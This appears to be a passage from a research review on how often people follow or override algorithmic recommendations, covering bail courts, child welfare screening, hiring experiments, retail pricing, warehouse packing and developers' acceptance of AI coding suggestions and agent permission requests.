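Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with placements in homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no algorithm and no formal budget, so the researchers used a simple decision tree to reconstruct the usual pattern of placements. They then counted departures from that pattern, which are not overrides in the strict sense.

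When the usual pattern pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to emergency shelter instead if more people had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 departures, was associated with 19% lower odds of this. The result fits the idea that people deviate from a rule more readily when doing so has fewer drawbacks, though it would also fit many other explanations based on scarcity.

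The odds of departing from the usual pattern were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may have been using their discretion early in the week, but difficult cases may have built up over the weekend.

### Which overrides does friction prevent?

Making overrides harder can lower the override rate by removing careless overrides, because people who have no good reason may not bother to invent one. It can also lower the rate by suppressing correct overrides, when a busy person decides that overriding isn't worth the trouble.

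The earlier example of 1,000 cases had 140 overrides, 100 right and 40 wrong, and ended with 140 wrong decisions. Suppose a new form reduces overrides to 100.

| Overrides that the form prevents | Right overrides left | Wrong overrides left | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong, 10 right | 90 | 10 | 120 |
| 20 wrong, 20 right | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| 10 wrong, 30 right | 70 | 30 | 160 |

The override rate falls from 14% to 10% in every row. The form helps only if more than half of the overrides it prevents are wrong. If it prevented overrides at random, about 29 of the 40 prevented overrides would have been right, which is close to the bottom row.

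Making overrides harder is therefore risky where most of them are right. Blocking overrides at random in the sample reviewed in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* would have stopped about two appropriate ones for every inappropriate one. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, where overrides made decisions less accurate on average, even an untargeted measure might help. Neither study tested this, and the overrides people give up when overriding is harder may differ from the average.

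The direct evidence is mixed on whether these measures improve decisions. The larger antibiotic trial is the best evidence that they can prevent mistakes, but its guideline was clear and its software exempted many unusual patients. The Philadelphia trial shows that a stronger barrier can block treatment that patients need. In Poland, some counsellors did not change profiles they thought were wrong, but nobody knows how often the counsellors were right.

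Checking only the remaining overrides cannot show whether making overrides harder improves decisions. If a very demanding form cut the 140 overrides to 40, of which 36 were right, the share of right overrides would rise from 71% to 90%. Yet total wrong decisions would rise from 140 to 168, because staff would make 36 fewer wrong overrides but leave 64 more of the algorithm's errors uncorrected. To detect this, an institution would have to introduce the requirement for a random group of staff and review the recommendations they followed as well as the ones they overrode.

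## Are overrides applied equally to different social groups?

People sometimes follow an algorithm's recommendations more often for one social group than for another. In Kentucky, a lenient bail recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail about twice as much for white defendants as for Black defendants, mostly because judges in counties with more white defendants followed the recommendation more often. Some experiments have found unequal treatment by ethnicity or income, but others have not. In some workplaces, overrides reduce the gaps between groups in the algorithm's recommendations.

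### The same score, a different result

Selective adherence means following a recommendation more often for people in some groups than for people in others with the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) use the term more narrowly, to mean adopting an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype about the person.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have exactly the same scores, so the algorithm recommends release for 800 people in each group and detention for 200. Judges follow 80% of the release recommendations for group A but only 65% for group B. They follow half the detention recommendations in both groups. They therefore release 740 people from group A and 620 from group B, a gap of 12 percentage points, even though the algorithm treated the groups identically. For either group:

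share released = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)

Here *p* is the share recommended for release, *a* is how often judges follow release recommendations, and *h* is how often they follow detention recommendations. A gap can arise if the groups differ in any of the three.

Measuring *a* and *h* separately is important because following a release recommendation helps the defendant, while following a detention recommendation harms them. The last row of the table shows what happens if judges also start following 90% of the detention recommendations for group B.

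| | Release advice followed | Detention advice followed | All advice followed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| Group B | 65% | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Group B, with stricter detention | 65% | 90% | 70% | 54% |

The difference in overall adherence shrinks from 12 points to 4, but the gap in releases grows from 12 to 20. A court that compared only overall override rates would think its judges had started treating the groups more equally.

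Comparing people with the same score can also miss unequal treatment in calculating the score. On Virginia's pretrial form, officers record whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that any job filling that time should count, even if the person had no tax papers for it. A stricter officer could record the same defendant as unemployed. If one group does more informal work, strict officers will give its members higher scores.

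### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In 2011, a Kentucky law made no money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines 383,080 bail decisions that 563 judges made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013, before and after the law. Judges overrode the new default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. The charges and criminal records that judges could see explained little of the change in the racial gap.

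Albright later repeated the analysis using cases from March 2011 onwards.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 points |
| No money bail if judges had followed the recommendations strictly | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| No money bail after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

The actual gap was nearly three times the 3.3 points that strict adherence would have produced. Even that figure overstates the recommendations' effect, because judges followed them less than half the time. About 46% of people with a lenient recommendation avoided money bail, compared with 16% of those just above the cutoff. If these rates had been the same for both races, the difference in recommendations would have produced a gap of only about 1 point (3.3% of 30 points). The rest reflects different decisions about people with the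 same recommendation, some of whom had different scores or charges.

After adjusting for the exact score, the charge, the county and other recorded facts, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points has a standard error of 3.5, so its size is uncertain. The larger increase for white defendants opened a racial gap that had barely existed before.

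#### Different judges, or the same judge?

A statewide gap can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge sets no money bail for 60% of defendants and handles 900 white and 100 Black defendants. A second judge sets no money bail for 30% and handles 500 white and 500 Black defendants. Together, they set no money bail for 690 of 1,400 white defendants (49%) and 210 of 600 Black defendants (35%).

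This is plausible because Black defendants were unevenly spread across Kentucky. They made up less than 5% of defendants in over half of its counties, but more than 30% in a handful. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who faced the same judge, the 8-point difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of the same law, Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also found that differences between courts accounted for the change in racial disparities.

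Judges responded less to the recommendation when a higher share of their defendants were Black. The response was 3.8 points smaller for every additional 10 points in that share, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average response of 15 points. Albright examined whether this could be explained by the judges' race, sex and experience, how competitive their elections were, how often people they had released committed misconduct, or local crime rates. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from blame in some counties than in others, but the evidence is only suggestive.

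In the 2019 analysis, differences between judges explained most of the change in the gap among low-risk defendants, but among moderate-risk defendants a gap remained even within the same judge's decisions. One possible reason is that judges saw only the label "moderate", which covered scores from 6 to 13, and Black defendants had higher scores on average. A judge who knows this might assume that a Black defendant labelled "moderate" scored higher than a white defendant with the same label, and so treat them differently even if both scored 8. Showing judges the exact score would remove that reason for guessing, though not any other bias.

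The later analysis is probably more reliable on this point because Kentucky changed its formula in March 2011, which changed the meaning of "moderate" partway through the 2019 data. But the later data cover less than three months before the law, which is too short to rule out a difference of several points within the same judge's decisions. The April 2025 version of Albright's paper omits the results by race, so all these figures come from earlier drafts and presentations.

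The distinction affects the remedy, even though it makes no difference to a Black defendant who has to pay bail when a white defendant with the same score elsewhere does not. Training judges to notice their own racial bias would do little to narrow a gap between counties, but getting judges in every county to follow the default at similar rates could close most of it.

### Other evidence from courts

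A risk score seems to have helped poor defendants in Travis County, Texas. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked into jail just before and after the county adopted the score. After the change, more defendants got out without paying bail and fewer stayed in jail, and poor defendants appear to account for these changes. This makes sense because defendants who could afford bail would often have got out anyway. The comparison shows who benefited from the whole policy, but not whether judges followed the score equally for rich and poor defendants with the same risk.

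Judges can also choose when to mention a score. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge might cite a high score when detaining one person but ignore a low score when detaining another. If judges do this more often for some groups, the tool will make existing disparities easier to defend.

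However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2024 review of 21 articles on risk assessment, by Lawson and others, found little evidence of disparate effects by race or ethnicity. The reviewers said few of the studies were of high quality, so this is weak reassurance.

### Experiments with identical cases

Court records can't show everything a judge knew, so two defendants who look alike in the data may have seemed different to the judge. Experiments avoid this problem by changing only one fact about an invented person.

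Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2019) reports an experiment with 340 judges. Some read about a relatively poor defendant and others about a more affluent one, with or without risk assessment information. The information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Judges may have read the same risk information as a sign of danger in the poor defendant and a reason for leniency toward the affluent one.

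The two studies examined different decisions, which may explain why this result appears to conflict with the Texas one. At sentencing, poverty may affect how a judge interprets risk. Money bail is an obstacle mainly for poor people, so a recommendation against it could help them more than other defendants, even if judges follow it less often in their cases.

Green and Chen (2019) tested members of the public instead of judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm. False alarms fell for both Black and white defendants, but the advice had unequal effects by race among high-risk defendants. Green and Chen called this pattern "disparate interactions", because the advice tended to push predictions up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Participants made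 their forecasts online and knew they wouldn't send anyone to jail, so the effect may be a different size in courts.

#### Dutch civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands about teachers' performance. In the first, participants saw a prediction about a teacher that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias.

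The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert as when it came from the algorithm. This suggests that the prejudice came from the participants, and that any adviser could have given them an excuse to act on it.

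The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The different result could also reflect civil servants' training and experience, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance. Repeating the experiment with civil servants now, years after the scandal, would help separate these explanations.

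### Following a biased algorithm

Results can also be unequal without selective adherence, when people follow a biased algorithm equally often for every group. Suppose an algorithm recommends selecting 60% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants, and rejecting the rest. If reviewers follow 90% of each kind of recommendation for both sexes, they will select 58% of the men and 42% of the women. This reduces the gap only from 20 percentage points to 16.

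In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would notice bias in an AI's recommendations. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

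In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an American experiment on résumé screening, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's advice favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters and had no stake in whom they hired, but the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that professional experience may not be enough to protect against biased advice.

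These experiments help explain why equal override rates across groups do not prove fairness. Correcting a biased algorithm requires unequal overrides. In the example, a reviewer who wanted equal results would have to reject more of the recommendations that favour men, or more of those that go against women.

### Why the results conflict

Riley notes that studies of courts tend to find that judges' overrides favour white defendants, while some studies of child welfare find that overrides reduce racial disparities. Both can be true because the effect of an override depends on whether the algorithm or the person is more biased. In Kentucky, the algorithm's recommendations differed little by race but judges' responses to them differed a lot, so discretion widened the racial gap. In Allegheny County, the child welfare tool's recommendations differed more by race than the staff's decisions did,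 so discretion narrowed the gap.

It is hard to measure how biased an algorithm is. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, call a bail algorithm discriminatory if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. Because misconduct is observed only for defendants who are released, the researchers had to estimate that likelihood from differences between randomly assigned judges. They found that algorithms trained on New York City data discriminated against Black defendants even though race was not an input.

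A discriminatory algorithm can still be fairer than the people who override it. Suppose that among equally risky defendants, an algorithm would release 80% of white and 75% of Black defendants, while judges acting alone would release 80% and 70%. The algorithm discriminates, but letting judges override it freely could double the gap from 5 to 10 percentage points. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, an algorithm reduced both crime and racial disparities compared with judges' actual decisions.

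Overrides can also help one disadvantaged group and harm another. Virginia's judges used their discretion in favour of young defendants but against Black ones. Swedish caseworkers shifted programme places from immigrants to people born in Sweden. Whether such a shift is unfair depends partly on what the decision leads to. Being flagged by the algorithm brings help in a Swedish job centre, but an investigation in Allegheny County and possible detention in a bail court.

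The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion, as the Allegheny studies showed. In Kentucky, the gap after the law was larger than both the gap before it and the gap the recommendations would have produced, so the judges compare badly with either baseline. An institution that wants to know whether its overrides are fair needs decisions from before the tool arrived, as well as the recommendations and final decisions since. It should also break them down by decision-maker, because Kentucky's statewide figures could not have shown that most of the gap came from differences between judges.

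## Does adherence rise or fall in the years after adoption?

Adherence has fallen in some places and risen in others. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a 2011 law recommended leniency, then returned to their old habits within a couple of years. Some managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed price recommendations more often after the company changed how it displayed them. But institutions also change their algorithms and staff, which is why few studies can show whether the same people came to rely on the same tool more or less.

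Adherence could rise if people grow used to a tool and stop checking it, as some experienced users of AI agents do when they let the agents act without approving each step. It could fall if people follow a new tool while it is getting attention, then go back to deciding as they did before. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) also consider a third possibility, that people gradually learn when the tool is reliable. In that case adherence could rise, fall or stay level while decisions improved.

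### Kentucky after the first years

According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the new default of no money bail. It rose by only four points, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

A falling release rate doesn't prove that judges followed the default less often, because the rate also depends on how many defendants can pay bail. Suppose judges set no money bail for 47 of 100 defendants, and 20 of the other 53 pay, so 67 are released. If judges later set higher amounts and only 15 of the 53 can pay, the release rate falls to 62% with no change in adherence.

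In Kentucky, though, Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which used more than a million cases, found that judges initially changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime had also increased after the law, so some judges may have gone back because they disliked the results rather than because they lost interest in the tool.

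Some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. Responses to the law also varied by county, so a statewide decline doesn't show that judges everywhere changed their behaviour.

Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a broader bail reform that included a risk score. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and two successive governors championed the reform. Kentucky's judges face elections, and voters may punish them for releasing someone who then commits a crime. This could plausibly explain the difference, but New Jersey's reform also made many changes besides adding a risk score.

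Release without money bail was still uncommon in Kentucky several years later, in 2018. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* describes the state's rate that year as very low compared with a national sample of felony defendants, and finds that release depended heavily on where people lived. Of those released, 89% faced no new charges before trial. This figure can't show how the people whom judges kept in jail would have behaved.

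The 2018 figures also can't extend the earlier trend, because Kentucky replaced its formula in 2013. Albright avoided this problem by studying only the period before the replacement, but those data end two years after the law.

### Before and after an election

Adherence can also change for only a few months. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges facing competitive partisan elections with judges who were not up for reelection. Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

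The study's online appendix covers 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced reelection in 2017. The researchers checked whether these judges' defendants had different scores or charges around the election, and repeated the analysis using only judges who heard cases in every quarter. These checks help distinguish changes in judges' behaviour from changes in caseload or in which judges were hearing cases.

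A court that tracked only its overall override rate could easily have missed the effect. Across the whole period, judges released 67% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because only 20% of recommendations were for detention, releasing 57% of the first group instead of 67% would lower the overall override rate only from 23% to 21%.

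Fear of blame probably explains the change better than trust in the algorithm does. If a judge releases someone against a detention recommendation and that person is arrested again, an opponent can easily criticise the decision. If judges had come to trust the tool, they would have had no reason to stop following it after the vote.

Misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny through this kind of election will not lead to more effective use of algorithms. But the study might have missed a small benefit. If judges detained an extra 10% of the high-risk group (20 of every 1,000 defendants), and 30% of those 20 would otherwise have committed misconduct, the misconduct rate among all defendants would fall by 0.6 points. The judges facing reelection heard roughly 865 cases a quarter, so the standard error of their quarterly misconduct rate would be about 1.1 points,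 which is larger than that fall.

### New staff and turnover

An office's adherence can rise because new people join who have never done the job without the tool. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether such people follow a score more closely, using 28,736 reports to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline from December 2016 to December 2019. Screeners counted as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after, and as junior if they had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Everyone else counted as temporary.

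| Screeners | Number | Share of reports | Increase in chance of investigation per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 40.7% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 16 | 34.1% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25.2% | 0.7 percentage points |

These estimates adjust for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. As the score rises from 5 to 15, the chance of an investigation increases by about 8 percentage points for reports handled by senior screeners and 11 for those handled by juniors. Senior screeners also investigated more reports at almost every score.

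The small difference between senior and junior screeners may not come from experience. Supervisors said they sometimes gave experienced staff more complex cases, where the score may be less useful. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good measure of whether a child was maltreated, so they could not test whether following the score more closely led to better decisions.

Their results do address a worry De-Arteaga and colleagues had raised about the software fault, that people hired after the tool's launch might not notice wrong scores. Junior screeners did as well as senior ones. Among reports without a "mandatory" flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. But the junior screeners worked alongside many colleagues who remembered the job without a score, so the results don't show what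 would happen once those colleagues had left.

Staff turnover can raise an office's adherence rate even when no individual follows the tool more often. Suppose experienced staff follow 60% of recommendations and newcomers follow 75%. When experienced staff handle 80% of cases, the office's adherence rate is 63%. If they handle only 20% a few years later, the rate is 72%. Even if both groups' rates fell by five points over that period, the office's rate would still rise, from 63% to 67%. An institution can avoid this mistake by tracking the same people over time, but it must also check whether those who stay are the ones who like the tool.

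### Prices, parcels and money transfers

Firms often record every recommendation and what staff did with it, which makes it easier to measure adherence repeatedly. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance sales at Zara. A computer recommended markdowns to the manager responsible for each country, who could set different prices. A prototype had raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the full launch in 2010, managers ignored the system's recommendations too often. According to IESE, the Spanish business school, they sometimes did so more than half the time, and cut prices when the system recommended leaving them alone.

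The managers kept their old habits after the new software was introduced. Before 2010, they had watched how quickly stock was selling and merged price categories to reduce the number of decisions they had to make. The algorithm was designed to maximise revenue instead. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that managers would depart from the recommendation.

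In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of departing from the algorithm's recommendation, but franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the algorithm more when they had more prices to set. Busy people may fall back on whichever routine feels easiest, which can be either the old rule of thumb or the algorithm's recommendation.

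Zara kept compliance voluntary and changed the screen twice over the next three years. It first displayed the revenue measure that the algorithm was maximising, which had no significant effect on adherence. It then added a reference point so managers could tell whether a figure was good. With both changes in place, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. UCLA Anderson Review reports only a slight increase among managers of Zara's own stores, who had already begun to take the measure into account. The researchers used comparison groups to estimate the effect of the changes, so greater familiarity alone would not explain the franchise result.

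Adherence can also rise because designers have changed the algorithm to better match what people already do. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba, whose warehouse software tells workers how to pack each order. The researchers built a new version that anticipated when workers would depart from its instructions, and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the packages that the new version targeted, departures fell from 30.1% to 24.5% and workers packed 4.5% faster. The paper's accepted version puts departures across all packages at 5.8%. If Alibaba had introduced the new version everywhere, its records would have shown rising adherence, which a manager could easily have mistaken for growing trust.

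A more recent set of figures has the same problem. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, accepted recommendations made up an average of 23.9% of the money transferred each day under a firm's old workflow, and 73.9% over about six months after a new algorithm replaced it. The operators may have found the new recommendations better from the first day, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the same operators would accept more or fewer of the same algorithm's recommendations over time.

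### Separating a trend in overrides from a trend in deference

An update to an algorithm can change the override rate without changing any decisions. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and detains all 60 who have threatened a witness. The algorithm doesn't take threats into account and recommends releasing those 60, so the judge makes 60 harsh overrides. The designers then update the algorithm to include threats, and it recommends detaining all 60. The override rate falls by six percentage points, but the judge is no more deferential than before.

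Child welfare staff in Allegheny County appear to have begun relying on the algorithm's score much more over time. Between December 2016 and July 2018, each extra point of displayed score was associated with a chance of investigation 1.6 percentage points higher for reports involving Black and white children. Between February and December 2019, the figure was 2.8 percentage points.

But the county had repaired the software fault by then. Staff could always see the correct records, so their decisions matched the score better once the computer used those records too. Adjusting for whether each displayed score was too low or too high raises the earlier figure to 2.6 points, close to the later one. After further adjustments for case details, the difference is larger, with 1.2 points in the earlier period and 1.9 in the later one. The county had also introduced a new version of the model in late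 2018, so even that difference could reflect a better score rather than greater deference.

The override rate can also change when a cutoff moves or the mix of cases changes. Changes in the mix of cases explain part of the change in adherence to the federal sentencing guidelines since *Booker*.

The studies differ in how well they deal with these changes.

| Evidence | Changes over time | What the comparison holds fixed |
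|---|---|---|
| Albright, Kentucky | New recommendations in 2011 | The scoring formula, and the main change in which offences led to arrest |
| Kentucky's release rate to 2015 | New recommendations, then a new formula | Neither |
| Angelova and colleagues, elections | Caseload and judges could change | Compares judges in the same period and checks the mix of cases |
| Cheng and Chouldechova, seniority | Fault repaired and model replaced | Compares screeners within the same month, adjusting for case details |
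| Van Mieghem and colleagues, packing | Algorithm changed deliberately | Random assignment makes the two groups of orders alike |
| *When to Commit and When to Defer* | Algorithm replaced | Neither the algorithm nor the workflow |

In Virginia, the effect of the risk recommendation on people close to the cutoff mostly disappeared after two years, which is more direct evidence that deference can decline over time.

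### Testing for habituation

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could directly measure the effect of long use. Some people would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, and the rest would gain or lose it at different times. The algorithm would stay the same throughout the trial.

Suppose that after a year, people who have never had the tool make the right decision in 70% of cases, and people using it for the first time do so in 78%. People who have used it all year get 74% right with the tool and 66% right when they lose access to it.

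| Effect | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users with people who never had it | +8 points |
| Habituation | Year-long users with first-time users | −4 points |
| Global | Year-long users with people who never had it | +4 points |
| Skilling | People who have just lost it with people who never had it | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial that gave the tool to half the staff would show the four-point improvement after a year. It wouldn't show that the tool had helped new users twice as much, or that long use had weakened people's unaided judgement. To find out whether deference had grown, researchers could make the same comparisons but measure agreement with the algorithm instead of correct decisions.

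Trials that show a score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County's did, are poorly suited to measuring how adherence changes over time, because every judge soon has some experience of the tool. The researchers who first analysed the Dane County trial found no sign that seeing a score in one case affected later decisions, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

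Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. The trial they propose would need enough decision-makers to fill several groups, and an institution willing to leave its algorithm unchanged until the end. Keeping it unchanged could be difficult if staff discovered a serious fault halfway through.

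## How often do knowledge workers accept suggestions from generative AI?

Generative AI writes text or code that a person can use, edit or ignore. Published acceptance rates range from about a fifth of chats in a customer service trial to 97% of permission requests from a coding tool, partly because studies count different things. Where researchers could tell good suggestions from bad ones, people accepted the bad ones almost as often.

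### Several rates from one session

Acceptance can mean the share of suggestions that a person takes, the share of suggested text that survives, the share of drafts that go out unedited, or the share of an AI agent's actions that a person approves. (An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as reading files and running commands.)

Suppose a code editor shows a developer 100 suggestions, totalling 10,000 characters. The developer accepts 30 of them, mostly long ones, which come to 6,000 characters. The developer then edits 12 of the 30, deleting 1,000 characters, and types another 1,250 by hand. An agent then asks permission to run 20 commands to test the code, and the developer approves 19.

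| What one counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Suggestions used without editing | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Suggested characters kept | 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% |
| Agent actions approved | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Final code written by AI | 5,000 of 6,250 characters | 80% |

The developer turned down 70% of the suggestions, yet the AI wrote 80% of the code.

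The editor's design also affects the acceptance rate. If the editor had withheld 40 suggestions that the developer would have rejected anyway, the rate would have been 50% (30 of 60) instead of 30% (30 of 100), with no change in the code. Repeated attempts can lower the rate. A developer who asks for the same function four times and keeps only the last version has accepted 25% of the suggestions, even though the AI wrote the whole function.

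### What a rejection means

A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone usually has a clear alternative, but a developer who rejects a block of code might take a completely different approach or write the same code with one name changed. Researchers can't simply count how many of the developer's rejections were right, because there is no fixed alternative to compare with the AI's code, and both versions may work, or neither.

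Editing a suggestion is a partial override, and the amount of text changed is a poor measure of the edit's importance. A support worker who changes "three days" to "ten days" in a 60-word draft keeps 98% of the words but corrects the fact the customer most needs. Another might rewrite half the draft to make it friendlier without changing its meaning.

People also choose when to ask for help, whereas a court usually scores every eligible defendant. Suppose a developer asks for 100 routine pieces of code and accepts 80. A year later the tool has improved, and the developer accepts 90 of 100 routine pieces. The developer now also asks for 100 difficult pieces and accepts 40. The acceptance rate has fallen from 80% to 65%, even though the tool is better and the developer relies on it more.

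### Writing code

Early tools mostly completed the line or block that a developer was typing. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) reports that a 2023 study of one such tool, GitHub Copilot, found that developers used 27% to 46% of its recommendations. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Google trial that measured speed rather than acceptance. It estimated that three AI features helped 96 of the company's engineers finish a task about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error.

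*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial measured how often developers accepted AI suggestions and how quickly they worked. It followed 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, through 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that newer ones have long since replaced.

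The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, a figure that leaves out three of the 16 because the researchers could not collect their Cursor records. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

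Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They could have stopped using it at any time, so their willingness to accept its code was a poor guide to whether it helped.

An acceptance rate can't show whether a tool saves time, because people must also check the suggestions they reject. Suppose checking a suggestion takes one minute and each accepted suggestion saves two. Someone who accepts 44 of 100 suggestions saves 88 minutes but spends 100 minutes checking, a net loss of 12 minutes. If each accepted suggestion saved three minutes, the same acceptance rate would produce a net gain of 32 minutes.

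#### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable because developers avoided having to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but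 considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

#### How much agent code survives

More recent data cover agents that write and change whole files. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into users' commits, the changes developers save to a project's history. People deleted 29.8%, and the agents overwrote most of the rest, typically after a user had asked for something different. Users kept 65.4% of the code that agents did not overwrite.

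Agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed lines, but they wrote nearly all the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%. The developers were early adopters who chose to install logging software, so other users may keep more or less agent-written code.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic said users approved 93% of requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

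The rise might mean that users had become less careful, but the agent might also have been proposing better actions, and Anthropic may not have calculated the two figures in the same way. Users had also been changing which actions needed approval, and the 97% excludes everything that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

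Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and users may care more about it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to study about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who approves nearly every command may still be directing the work.

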